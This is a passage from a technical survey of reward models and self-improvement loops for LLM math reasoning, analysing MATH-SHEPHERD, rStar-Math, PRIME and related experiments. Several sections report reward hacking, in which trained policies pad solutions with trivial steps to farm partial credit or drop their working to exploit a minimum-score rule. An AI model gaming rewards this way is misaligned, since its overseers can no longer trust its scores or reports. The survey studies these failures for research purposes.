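| "Two dozen is 24 cookies." | 0.5 | 0.625 | +0.125 | −0.5 |
| "4 × 24 = 86 cookies." | 0.625 | 0.125 | −0.5 | −0.625 |
| "86 ÷ 16 is about 5." | 0.125 | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

The rewards add up to −0.5, which is the final chance of 0 minus the initial chance of 0.5. The false multiplication gets the most negative reward. A step that only restates the question doesn't change the chance, so its reward is 0.

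The cancellation doesn't require good estimates. If the reward model had put the middle value at 0.7 instead of 0.125, the credit would have gone to the wrong lines, but the total would still have been −0.5. This is a case of the theorem on potential-based reward shaping that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 for reinforcement learning in general. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, as a consequence, no policy can raise its total by looping through the same states.

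The guarantee requires a true verdict at the end. If a loop has no answer key and uses the reward model's own final score as *V_T*, the step rewards still telescope, but to that score minus a constant. The policy then learns to finish on a high score, much as it would with an outcome reward model. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses the same cancellation to avoid scoring intermediate sentences, applying its bonus to whole solutions under GRPO.

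In practice, training also breaks the cancellation in small ways. Standardising step rewards subtracts the group's average from each one. If the average step reward is 0.05, a ten-step solution loses 0.5 and a three-step solution loses 0.15, so the method now favours shorter solutions. *TACO* (2026), which rewards changes in estimated correctness when a model uses tools, therefore treats the theorem as a reason for its design, not a guarantee. *Length Value Model* (2026) adds that the estimates should stay fixed while the policy trains, because otherwise the reward would change during training.

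A model that labels its own steps has a further limitation. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rewarding Progress* that if progress is measured by the current policy's chances of success, rewarding it gives the same update as rewarding the final answer alone. The standard algorithm already estimates how much each step helped from sampled outcomes. Exact values could make those estimates less noisy, but they would not change the direction in which the policy is trained.

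Setlur and colleagues therefore measured progress with a different model, which they call a prover, and added the result to the outcome reward. They credited each step only with its own change, because including the changes from later steps would make the prover's estimates cancel out, as in the table. The prover also has to be moderately capable. A very strong one can succeed from almost any step and a very weak one from almost none, so neither one's chance of success changes much between steps. In their experiments with Google's Gemma models, the best prover for policies of both 2 and 9 billion parameters was the original 2-billion-parameter model, which both policies surpassed within a few updates.

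### Adding up raw scores changes the goal

If each step's reward were its score instead of the change in score, a solution with three real steps scored 0.9 each would get a total reward of 2.7. A solution with ten trivial steps at the same score would get 9.0, regardless of the final answer.

Trivial steps can easily score well. A step that only restates the question gets a high rollout label when the completer usually solves the problem, and a reward model that checks for errors will find none in it.

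A bonus for the right answer may not fix this. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, weighted correctness at 5 and step scores at 1. Under those weights, the short solution scores 7.7 if its answer is right, but a wrong solution with nine trivial steps scores higher. The KL penalty only slows the drift. With β = 1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the 9.0 solution over the 2.7 solution by e^6.3, or about 545. Gao and colleagues saw policies learn this exploit in training, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes it as farming partial credit.

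Gao and colleagues tried two fixes. Their "Clip" rule turns every score above a threshold into 0 and every lower score into a penalty, so extra steps can never add reward. Their "Delta" rule subtracts the next step's score from the current one, which is the reverse of rewarding progress. The total is then the first step's score plus the reward for correctness. Padding can't raise that total, but the policy still gains a little by choosing a first step that scores well, so the rule slightly changes the goal.

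The repairs made step scores safe to use, but the scores added little accuracy. On MATH, a small Qwen2 model reached 30.58 percent after training on correctness alone, 30.68 percent with Delta and 31.44 percent with both rules. Gains this small are roughly what one would expect if repaired step rewards mostly redistribute credit that the answer key already provides.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum of the step scores with the minimum. Every step up to and including the worst one is credited with the worst step's score, and later steps get nothing. They do this by weighting each score *r* by e^(−*r*/*T*), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. When *T* is small, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score. Ten steps at 0.9 are then worth 0.9 in total, the same as three such steps. However, removing a step can never lower the minimum, so the rule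 can reward a policy for leaving out its working, and their policies eventually did leave it out.

### Choosing among finished solutions

Cheng and colleagues took the minimum step score from reranking, which already used it. Reranking compares whole solutions, so it has to combine a process reward model's step scores into one number, and *MATH-SHEPHERD* uses the lowest. One false step is enough to spoil an argument, but an average can hide it. Steps scored 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 average 0.63, while their minimum is 0.1. Multiplying the scores would also expose the bad step, but it would penalise length, since ten steps at 0.9 multiply to only 0.35. The minimum penalises length too, though less, because a longer solution gives the reward model more chances to score a sound step too low.

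Suppose the policy writes five solutions to another problem, with these answers and worst-step scores:

| Solution | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 15 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.20 |

Majority voting returns 12, by three votes to two. Best-of-N returns 15, the answer of the solution with the highest score, 0.80. Score-weighted voting returns 12, because the scores for 12 total 1.20 and those for 15 total 1.00.

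Best-of-N relies entirely on the score of solution 4. If that score is a fluke, the answer is wrong, and drawing more samples makes a fluke more likely. In weighted voting, an answer wins only if several solutions share it or one solution has a very large lead. The result also depends on the size of the scores and not just their order. Squaring all five scores leaves the best-of-N choice unchanged, but the totals become 0.49 for 12 and 0.68 for 15, so the weighted vote switches to 15. Weighted voting is therefore an awkward fit for reward models like Guan and colleagues', which learn only which of two steps is better.

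Whether it is better to pick the highest-scored solution or take a weighted vote depends on the benchmark. With 256 solutions per problem from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, *MATH-SHEPHERD* reports 93.2 percent on GSM8K from picking the highest-scored solution and 92.4 percent from weighted voting. On 500 MATH problems, weighted voting did better, with 45.2 percent against 44.5 percent. The paper argues that adding votes makes the selection worse when the reward model is strong enough for the task.

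### Why the second use adds less than the first

In many versions of the loop, the reward model used to train the policy also reranks the policy's answers. The gains from training and reranking don't simply add up, because both come from the same reward model.

Imagine 100 solutions to one problem, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. The reward model gives high scores to all the right ones, low scores to 30 of the wrong ones, and mistakenly high scores to the other 10. Reranking picks at random among the high scorers. Training removes low-scoring solutions and leaves the ratio of the others alone, as the formula for the optimum implies when their scores are equal. (The counts are invented.)

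| | Right | Wrong, low score | Wrong, high score | Accuracy of one sample | Accuracy after reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 86% |
| Partly trained | 60 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 86% |
| Fully trained | 60 | 0 | 10 | 86% | 86% |

Reranking adds 26 points before training, 11 points halfway through and nothing at the end. The gain shrinks because training removes the errors that the reward model can detect, not because the reward model gets worse. The remaining errors are the ones it scores highly.

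The algebra also shows that reranking can have the same effect as training with a smaller β. Suppose that reranking picks a solution with probability proportional to e^(*r*/*c*), a softer version of best-of-N. Applied to a policy already at the optimum, it gives probabilities proportional to π_ref(*y*) e^(*r*/β + *r*/*c*). If β and *c* are both 0.2, this is equivalent to training at β = 0.1 without reranking. Korbak and colleagues make the general point that fine-tuning a model and filtering its outputs are two ways of approximating one target distribution. Using both therefore shifts the output further towards solutions that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

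In practice, training stops short of the optimum and doesn't include the test problems. Reranking scores the policy's answers to a new problem, so it can still catch errors that the policy has not learned to avoid. But the errors removed by training and by reranking should overlap noticeably. The DeepMind experiments on GSM8K fit this pattern, since training against the same reward model removed few errors beyond those that reranking alone had removed.

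*MATH-SHEPHERD*, which found that reranking by score alone did worse than a plain vote after training, suggests instead that the original reward model was too weak to supervise the improved policy. *DeepSeekMath* raises a similar concern, and so keeps training its reward model on fresh solutions, mixed with 10 percent of older data. Under both explanations, a fresh reward model should help. A second reward model of the same strength, trained separately on the same old solutions, should do better than the first if the overlap matters and its mistakes are different, but not if weakness is the whole problem.

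Training can also leave less room for a reranker to improve accuracy, even if the reranker is independent. A reranker can only pick a right answer that is among the samples, so its accuracy can't exceed pass@K, the share of problems with at least one right solution in K samples. *DeepSeekMath* found that training raised the accuracy of majority voting but not pass@K, which left a reranker less room to improve on the vote. In Setlur and colleagues' experiments with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the policy trained on an outcome reward model had a lower pass@K at 64 or more samples than an earlier, supervised version of the model, perhaps because its solutions had become too alike. The team had also fine-tuned the model on its own correct solutions between the two versions, so the outcome rewards may not account for the whole drop. A policy trained with a prover's step rewards as well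 as the outcome rewards had a pass@K more than 7 percent higher than the outcome-trained one at every sample size up to 128.

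## One full turn of the loop, measured

*MATH-SHEPHERD* (December 2023) directly tests how far training and reranking overlap. It trained a policy against a reward model, used the same reward model to rerank the policy's answers before and after that training, and reported a plain majority vote for comparison. Its models are weak by current standards, but it covers every stage of a single round, so readers can see roughly what each stage added.

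### Who did what

In the idealised loop, one model does everything. Here the work was spread over several:

| Job | Model | What it had trained on |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the solutions to be labelled, 15 per problem each | A 7B and a 13B model | GSM8K and MATH training sets |
| Completing them from each step, eight times | LLemma-7B | MetaMATH, a large set of worked solutions |
| Scoring steps | Mistral-7B | The labelled solutions |
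| Policy | Mistral-7B | MetaMATH |

The policy therefore never graded its own steps. The experiment resembles self-improvement mainly because the reward model and the policy started from the same 7-billion-parameter model. In a small check, the rollout labels were correct up to 86 percent of the time.

During PPO, the policy answered questions from MetaMATH, and each step received the reward model's raw score. Gao and colleagues later saw policies exploit rewards of this kind by padding their solutions, but here accuracy rose. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 used here, the formula for the optimal policy implies that a score difference of 0.8 between two solutions would multiply the odds of the higher-scoring one relative to the other by e^20, or about 485 million. The trained policy improved by a few points, so training must have stopped far short of the optimum.

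### Single answers before and after training

The team first tested the policy with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token and gives one answer per problem. They also used the Mistral reward models to train a second policy, LLaMA2-7B. All figures are percentages of test problems solved.

| Training | Mistral-7B, GSM8K | Mistral-7B, MATH | LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | LLaMA2-7B, MATH |
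|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMATH only | 77.9 | 28.6 | 66.6 | 19.2 |
| Then rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 79.0 | 29.9 | 68.5 | 19.9 |
| Or PPO with an outcome reward model | 81.8 | 31.3 | 70.8 | 20.8 |
| Or PPO with the process reward model | 84.1 | 33.0 | 73.2 | 21.6 |

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning needs no reward model. The policy generates eight solutions to each question and is then trained further on those that reach the right answer. This helped only slightly, which the team attributed to MetaMATH already containing solutions filtered in much the same way.

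PPO with the process reward model did best in all four columns, but PPO with an outcome reward model achieved 61 to 67 percent of the same gain, leaving roughly a third attributable to the step labels. For Mistral-7B, that third is about 30 of the 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 85 of the 5,000 in MATH. These differences are modest, and the four columns aren't independent tests, since the same kind of Mistral reward model supervised both policies.

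The table also lacks a row for PPO rewarded directly by the answer key. Both reward models learned from the key, so the experiment can't show whether a learned score beats checking the answer. Gao and colleagues made that comparison with a different model and found that repaired step scores added less than one point on MATH.

### Reranking before and after training

For the reranking test, the team drew 256 solutions per problem from Mistral-7B, before and after PPO with the process reward model. They repeated the draw three times and averaged the results. To save compute on MATH, they used MATH500, the 500 test problems that Lightman and colleagues had held out.

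| How the answer was chosen | GSM8K, before PPO | GSM8K, after PPO | MATH500, before PPO | MATH500, after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 83.9 | 87.4 | 35.1 | 42.3 |
| Process reward model, best-of-256 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 37.3 | 41.1 |
| Process reward model, weighted voting | 86.3 | 89.1 | 38.3 | 43.5 |
| Outcome reward model, best-of-256 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 36.4 | 41.3 |
| Outcome reward model, weighted voting | 86.6 | 89.0 | 38.0 | 43.1 |

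On MATH500, picking the solution that the process reward model scored highest beat a plain vote by 2.2 points before PPO but lost to it by 1.2 points afterwards. Weighted voting still beat the plain vote after PPO, but its lead fell from 3.2 points to 1.2.

The effect was milder on GSM8K, where the lead of best-of-256 fell from 3.2 points to 1.0 and that of weighted voting from 2.4 to 1.7. The paper's claim that reranking by score alone is inferior to voting after training is true only of MATH500.

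The reversal on MATH500 rests on six problems out of 500, which would be weak evidence on its own. The pattern is convincing because all eight leads over the vote shrank, with both reward models and on both problem sets.

The GSM8K results also suggest that the process reward model was strong enough for the old policy but not for the new one. Combining its scores with votes gave a worse result than using the scores alone before PPO, but a better one after PPO. The paper's rule of thumb is that adding votes makes results worse when a reward model is strong enough for the task.

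The gains from training and reranking partly overlapped. Compared with a plain vote before PPO, weighted voting alone added 3.2 points on MATH500 and PPO alone added 7.2. Together they added 8.4 points, less than the 10.4-point sum of their separate gains. On GSM8K, weighted voting alone added 2.4 points, PPO alone added 3.5, and the two together added 5.2.

PPO also improved the majority vote on both sets, so it did more than make the policy give its most common answers more often. That alone would have left the vote unchanged. On GSM8K, a single answer from the policy after PPO was right 84.1 percent of the time, about as often as a majority vote over 256 answers from the policy before PPO.

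### How much of the headline comes from the reward model

The paper's abstract gives 84.1 and 33.0 percent for the trained policy, then says that verification raises these to 89.1 and 43.5 percent. A reader could easily credit the reward model with the extra 10.5 points on MATH. But the 43.5 is a weighted vote, and a plain vote over the same solutions gets 42.3 with no reward model at all. (The 33.0 is also from the full MATH test set and the 43.5 from MATH500, although the team found that the two give similar results.)

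Step labels made almost no difference at this last stage. Weighting the votes by the outcome reward model's scores gives 43.1 percent, or two fewer problems out of 500. On GSM8K the gap is 0.1 points, or about one problem. In both cases the policy had already trained on step scores, so the labels may still have helped earlier. Measuring how much they helped the finished system would require reranking the answers of the policy trained on outcome scores, and the paper reports no such test.

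The step labels look more valuable with larger models. The team also used larger reward models, built on LLaMA2-70B for GSM8K and LLemma-34B for MATH, to rerank answers from three larger policies trained on MetaMATH but not with PPO.

| Policy | GSM8K, vote | GSM8K, process best-of-256 | MATH500, vote | MATH500, outcome-weighted vote | MATH500, process-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0 | 93.2 | 39.4 | 42.0 | 45.2 |
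| LLemma-34B | 82.6 | 90.9 | 44.2 | 45.4 | 47.3 |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2 | 93.3 | 45.4 | 47.0 | 48.1 |

Here the process reward model beat the outcome reward model by 1.1 to 3.2 points on MATH500, even when votes were included. It also did better on a Hungarian national exam, which was outside both data sets. LLemma-34B's greedy answers earned 46 of 100 points. Using the outcome reward model to choose among 256 solutions raised the score to 54, and using the process reward model raised it to 63. But the exam had only 33 questions, and the comparison doesn't include a vote.

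### Why the reward model helped less after training

The team attributed this result to the reward model being too weak for the improved policy. They thought further rounds could help, but left those to future work. Alternatively, PPO may have already removed the errors this reward model could detect.

The outcome reward model offers a rough test, because PPO had not trained this policy against it. If the process reward model's margin over the vote had shrunk only because PPO had already trained the policy on its scores, the outcome reward model should have kept more of its own lead. In best-of-256, the outcome reward model's lead over the vote fell from 2.3 points to 0.2 on GSM8K, and from 1.3 points to a deficit of 1.0 on MATH500. The process reward model lost about as much on GSM8K and somewhat more on MATH500. This favours the team's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the two reward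 models shared a base model, an answer key and a pool of solutions, and so probably missed many of the same errors.

The three larger policies show the same pattern. On MATH500, the process-weighted vote beat the plain vote by 5.8 points for LLaMA2-70B, 3.1 for LLemma-34B and 2.7 for DeepSeek-67B. The lead was smaller for policies whose plain vote was more accurate, even though none of them had been trained against the reward model. Three policies from different families are a small sample.

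*MATH-SHEPHERD* also varied the sizes of the policy and reward model. When the two were the same size, at 7, 13 or 70 billion parameters, the process reward model beat voting. As the number of candidates grew, the 70B reward model became more useful, but accuracy with 7B reward models tended to fall, apparently because they too often ranked wrong solutions highest.

The difference was clearer when the reward model and the policy were different sizes. A 70B reward model greatly improved the answers of a 7B policy, but a 7B reward model choosing among a 70B policy's solutions did worse than a vote. The team concluded that the reward model should be more powerful than the policy it checks or trains. This is a difficulty for self-improvement, because a model that supplies its own reward model starts without that advantage, and a successful round improves only the policy.

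The reward model's training data matter as well as its size. On MATH, a reward model trained on the automatic labels beat one trained on OpenAI's human labels. The team attributed this to having four times as much data and to the human labels covering GPT-4's solutions, which differed from those of the open models under test. After PPO, a policy may likewise write solutions that differ from the ones its reward model learned from.

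Later work found the same limit with much stronger policies. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained a newer model on the *MATH-SHEPHERD* labels and had it choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Its choices averaged 64.3 percent accuracy across seven benchmarks, compared with 66.2 percent for a vote among the eight. At least one of the eight solutions was right 74.7 percent of the time, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Labels made by the same method from newer models' solutions raised the average to 65.9 percent, still slightly below the vote. That data set was also about twice as large, so the newer solutions may not explain the whole improvement.

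Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, tested QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning without step labels. They used a 72B process reward model to rerank the models' answers on three mathematics contests. With 64 solutions per problem, best-of-N matched majority voting in all six comparisons. When each model judged its own solutions, it beat majority voting in three of the six, by one or two problems. But on one hard problem, QwQ-32B approved 55 of its 64 solutions, and only two of the 55 were right.

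### What the round took from outside

The largest outside contribution was the fine-tuning data, which was made before the round began. In *MetaMath*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) built it from the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K and the 7,500 in MATH. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo, a stronger model from OpenAI, write new solutions, rephrase the questions and solve reversed versions, in which the answer is given and one of the original numbers is missing. They kept only solutions that matched the known answers, which left 395,000 examples.

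Fine-tuning on GPT-3.5-Turbo's worked solutions raised LLaMA-2-7B from 14.6 to 66.5 percent on GSM8K, and from 2.5 to 19.8 percent on MATH. PPO in *MATH-SHEPHERD* then added 6.6 and 2.4 points to a very similar model. By this measure, the gains from fine-tuning were about seven or eight times as large as those from the round of PPO.

After PPO, the trained Mistral-7B scored close to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model that had supplied its examples. It reached 84.1 percent on GSM8K and 33.0 percent on MATH, while Yu and colleagues list GPT-3.5-Turbo at 80.8 and 34.1 percent. The prompts differed, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that the round took the policy far beyond its teacher.

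GPT-3.5-Turbo also produced many of the question variants that the policy was trained on during PPO. The round itself added a reward model, trained on the results of checking LLemma-7B's completions against the answer key, and used its scores for new solutions to train the policy.

The *MATH-SHEPHERD* team released the trained policy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An outside team, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), later tested it in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using 1,205 new problems that people had written to match GSM8K. Human solvers found the two sets about equally hard. The policy solved 82.6 percent of GSM8K but only 75.4 percent of the new problems. Only one of the more than 60 other models tested had a bigger drop.

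They doubted that the policy had memorised the test questions, because it gave the text of those questions a fairly low probability. They suspected that it had picked up information about how GSM8K problems are solved from the reward model. But they didn't report results for the policy before PPO, and training on MetaMATH, which contains many variants of GSM8K training problems, could have had the same effect. Mistral-7B without any of this training dropped 2.7 points on the new problems, to only 36.4 percent, so most of the trained policy's skill was real. Still, the trained policy's 7.2-point drop is larger than the 6.2 points that PPO added on GSM8K, and nobody can say how much of that gain carries over to new problems without testing the earlier policy.

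## Experiments that repeat the loop over several rounds

After a single round, the policy has improved, but the reward model was trained on the old policy's solutions. Later projects retrained the reward model over two rounds, over four rounds, or after every batch of solutions. If gains stop because the reward model is outdated, these runs should keep improving for longer.

### Two rounds in 2024

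*DeepSeekMath* trained its first reward model on labels made with the *MATH-SHEPHERD* method, then used it to train a 7-billion-parameter policy on about 144,000 questions related to GSM8K and MATH. It then updated the reward model on the improved policy's solutions and resumed training the policy. Two such rounds raised accuracy, the first by more than the second, though the paper plots these results without giving exact numbers. Since the later policy had also trained for longer, the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from updating the reward model.

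In *DeepSeekMath*, training raised majority-vote accuracy but not pass@K. The paper concluded that the policy had become more likely to correctly answer problems it could already solve, but could not solve a wider range of problems. This limit matters more with each round, because a problem the policy never solves gives the next round no right solution to reinforce, and rollouts label every step bad. The paper suggested that its choice of questions may be partly responsible, since they all came from the policy's earlier fine-tuning data. It proposed trying unfamiliar questions and tree search.

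A side experiment with a 1.3-billion-parameter model showed that solutions can become outdated too. One version trained on correct solutions from the starting model, and the other on correct solutions from the policy as it improved. They did about equally well at first, but the second was clearly ahead later.

Zhang, Zhoubian and colleagues (2024) used tree search in *ReST-MCTS* and reported figures for both rounds. They trained their first reward model partly on 11,554 science questions with correct worked solutions. As negative examples, they used alternative steps written by a weak language model, which they simply assumed were wrong. In each round, the reward model guided the policy's search for solutions to a fixed set of problems. The team fine-tuned the policy on the solutions that reached the known answer, and trained the reward model further on values from the search trees.

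These values measure progress as well as soundness. A solution starts with a value of 0. A step is good if the search tree reaches the right answer from it, and bad otherwise. If the value before a step is *v* and the solution will need *m* more steps after it, a good step adds (1 − *v*)/(*m* + 1) and a bad step subtracts the same amount, with a minimum of 0. In a three-step solution without mistakes, the values are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the second step is bad, two more steps are still needed after it, so the value falls from 1/3 to 1/9.

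The table gives the percentage of problems solved, with the change from the previous round in brackets. The average covers MATH, GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) and CEval-Hard (Chinese exam questions).

| Policy | Test | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | MATH | 20.8 | 31.4 (+10.7) | 34.3 (+2.9) |
| | Average | 24.8 | 27.6 (+2.8) | 29.0 (+1.5) |
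| Mistral-7B, after MetaMATH | MATH | 29.3 | 31.1 (+1.7) | 24.4 (−6.7) |
| | Average | 22.3 | 24.8 (+2.5) | 26.5 (+1.7) |
| SciGLM-6B | MATH | 25.2 | 24.9 (−0.3) | 23.9 (−1.0) |
| | Average | 33.6 | 33.8 (+0.2) | 35.9 (+2.1) |

All three models' average scores rose in every round, which Zhang and colleagues describe as continuous improvement. But two of the three ended with lower MATH scores than they started with, although the training problems were mainly mathematical. Most of the rise in Mistral's average came from CEval-Hard, where its score went from 9.9 to 26.3 percent. Guessing would score about 25 percent on this four-option multiple-choice test, so the model may mostly have learned to answer in the expected format.

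LLaMA's large first-round gain has a similar explanation. With a few worked examples in its prompt and no training, the original model scored 30.0 percent on MATH and averaged 29.0 percent. After two rounds of the loop, the model had about the same average and scored about four points higher on MATH.

The step values contributed little to LLaMA's MATH score. Two rounds of a simpler method, which samples solutions and keeps those that match the answer key, reached 33.5 percent, less than a point below the score with step values. The values were more useful for choosing answers. After the first round, search guided by the reward model didn't consistently beat majority voting with the same amount of computation. After further training it did, and its best MATH score was 48.5 percent, compared with 42.5 percent for majority voting. Both the policy and the reward model had changed by then, so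 either could be responsible for the improvement.

### Four rounds of rStar-Math

In January 2025, Guan and colleagues published rStar-Math, which ran the loop for four rounds on 747,000 problems with known answers. In each round, they ran their tree search on every problem and kept the two correct solutions per problem with the highest average step values. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these solutions, starting from the original model each time. They then trained a new preference model, starting from the fine-tuned policy. From the third round, the latest preference model also guided the search by giving each new step an initial value, which the search then revised.

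The next table shows how well each round's policy did when it gave one answer per problem, without search. The MATH column uses the 500-problem version, and AIME 2024 is a set of 30 problems from an American contest.

| Policy | MATH | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 21.8 | 0.0 | 91.6 |
| Round 1 | 69.6 (+10.8) | 34.7 (+12.9) | 3.3 (+3.3) | 88.4 (−3.2) |
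| Round 2 | 73.6 (+4.0) | 39.0 (+4.3) | 10.0 (+6.7) | 89.1 (+0.7) |
| Round 3 | 75.8 (+2.2) | 44.1 (+5.1) | 16.7 (+6.7) | 89.3 (+0.2) |
| Round 4 | 78.4 (+2.6) | 47.1 (+3.0) | 26.7 (+10.0) | 89.7 (+0.4) |

The first round brought the largest gains on MATH and OlympiadBench, and later rounds still brought smaller gains. On the AIME problems, gains grew in later rounds, although the round-four gain was only three problems.

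The team measured the preference models separately by using each one to guide a search with the round-one policy. The table compares these results with those of the full system, in which the policy and preference model came from the same round.

| Round | MATH, round-one policy | MATH, full system | OlympiadBench, round-one policy | OlympiadBench, full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.2 | 75.2 | 35.7 | 35.7 |
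| 2 | 84.1 (+8.9) | 86.6 (+11.4) | 52.7 (+17.0) | 59.4 (+23.7) |
| 3 | 85.2 (+1.1) | 87.0 (+0.4) | 59.5 (+6.8) | 61.6 (+2.2) |
| 4 | 87.0 (+1.8) | 89.4 (+2.4) | 61.5 (+2.0) | 65.3 (+3.7) |

Between rounds one and four, the full system gained 14.2 points on MATH and 29.6 on OlympiadBench. Replacing only the round-one preference model with the final one produced 11.8 and 25.8 of those points, respectively. The policy's single answers improved by 8.8 points on MATH over the same rounds, but the better policy added only 2.4 points when the final preference model guided the search. These gains overlap because a well-guided search already finds many of the solutions that a better policy would write at the first attempt. *MATH-SHEPHERD* found the same overlap between training and reranking.

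The preference model improved most in round two, partly because the first model was weak. The first model had learned from solutions written by a much larger model, with step values that were unreliable because they came from only eight search rollouts per problem. In round two, the team doubled the number of rollouts and used solutions from the 7B policy. Because they made both changes at once, it's unclear which mattered more.

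The later preference models were trained on solutions from later policies, yet they guided the round-one policy increasingly well. Better step values and a wider range of solved problems probably mattered more here than a close match between the reward model and the policy it scores, because the guidance should have become worse if the match mattered most.

### Where rStar-Math stopped

The run ended while accuracy was still rising, because it was running out of usable problems. The search found correct solutions to 60.2 percent of the collection in the first round, then 66.6, 77.9 and 90.3 percent in the next three. To reach the last figure, the team gave unsolved problems another 64 search rollouts, then up to 128 if necessary, and doubled the number of candidate steps. This raised the share of Olympiad-level problems solved from 62.2 to 80.6 percent.

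Guan and colleagues then looked at 20 of the unsolved problems and found that the answer key was wrong for 19. They concluded that the remaining problems were of low quality and stopped. Many were synthetic problems that GPT-4 had written along with their answers. The team had kept a synthetic problem if at least three of GPT-4's ten solutions agreed, which is a weak check. During training they also dropped synthetic problems that the search solved less than half the time, trusting the model's own results over the answer key.

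More search at answering time had also nearly stopped helping. The final system scored 89.4 percent on MATH with eight searched solutions per problem and 90.0 percent with 64, a gain of three problems out of 500. A searched solution to a MATH problem took about 5,450 tokens on average, so going from eight to 64 raised the total per problem from roughly 44,000 tokens to 349,000. The same increase raised accuracy by 0.3 points on OlympiadBench and 1.5 points on a set of college problems.

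According to the paper's abstract, the method improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 58.8 to 90.0 percent, but the first figure is for a single answer and the second is for the best of 64 searched solutions. The final policy's single answers scored 78.4 percent, so training accounts for 19.6 points of the difference and search for the other 11.6.

### How much of the gain was self-taught

In the first round, the solutions came from DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, a model with 236 billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the policy. Generating them took about two weeks on 80 high-end GPUs, while the second and third rounds took three days each on 60 older ones. The first round produced 10.8 points of the policy's total gain of 19.6 on MATH. Its use of a larger model is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the method as working without distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs).

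By round four, the policy's single answers beat those of its first teacher, a larger model, on five of seven tests, including MATH (78.4 to 75.3 percent) and OlympiadBench (47.1 to 37.6 percent). The policy remained behind on GSM8K and on AMC 2023, another American contest. Copying the teacher's solutions could hardly have produced a lead of almost ten points on OlympiadBench, so the later rounds must have helped.

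A more serious objection is that Guan and colleagues used an answer key to score every finished solution when they generated training data, even after the preference model had begun to guide the search. They acknowledge that other subjects would need their own source of feedback, such as test cases for computer programs, human labels or checks by another language model.

One of their experiments helps to separate the key's contribution from that of the search. They took the round-three policy, which scored 75.8 percent on MATH, and sampled solutions from it without search. They then fine-tuned the original model on two correct solutions per problem:

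| How they chose the training solutions | MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the correct ones | 72.4 | 41.0 |
| Correct ones ranked by an outcome reward model | 73.4 | 44.7 |
| Tree search with step values (round four) | 78.4 | 47.1 |

With the answer key as the only filter, a fourth round would have made the policy worse than it was after the third, but tree search made it better. The search also rejected steps whose Python code failed to run, and its extra rollouts solved more of the hard problems. The six-point difference on MATH therefore reflects the whole search procedure, not just the step values.

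How far the result applies to other models is also uncertain. The paper reports gains for four models, but the team had only enough computing power to run the four rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They fine-tuned the other three on Qwen's round-four solutions and used Qwen's final preference model to guide their searches. Phi3-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters, rose from 41.4 to 68.0 percent on MATH with single answers, and to 86.4 percent with search. These results show that the loop's solutions are good training data, but the solutions used to train Phi3-mini came from a larger model that specialised in mathematics.

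Qwen's own conventionally fine-tuned version of the same 7B model scored 82.6 percent on MATH with a single answer, compared with 78.4 percent for the loop's model. Qwen's version reached 88.4 percent, only a point below rStar-Math, when a 72B outcome reward model chose among eight of its solutions. rStar-Math did much better on OlympiadBench, scoring 65.3 percent against 49.9, but each of its solutions took far more computing because the search generated 32 candidates for every step. The paper doesn't compare these results with a majority vote.

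### Updating the reward model after every batch

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) shortened the round to a single batch. Its method, PRIME, uses Yuan and colleagues' implicit rewards, which need only a label for whether each whole solution is correct. Policy training already produces those labels, so the reward model can learn from the same solutions as the policy, without extra rollouts.

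They began with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and fine-tuned it on 230,000 examples with solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, another much larger model. The policy, the reward model and the fixed reference model all started as copies of the result. Since the reward model and the reference were identical, every step initially scored zero. Training then repeated this cycle:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems.
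2. An answer key checks the mathematics, and test cases check the code.
3. A filter removes problems that the policy solves too often or too rarely.
4. The reward model scores every token of the remaining solutions, and then trains on the verdicts.
5. The policy trains on the sum of two advantages, one from the token scores and one from the verdicts.

The table shows average accuracy on seven tests, five in mathematics and two in programming.

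| Training cycles | Average accuracy | Change since previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8 | |
| 80 | 36.8 | +8.0 |
| 160 | 36.5 | −0.3 |
| 240 | 41.0 | +4.5 |
| 320 | 41.7 | +0.7 |
| 592 | 43.9 | +2.2 |

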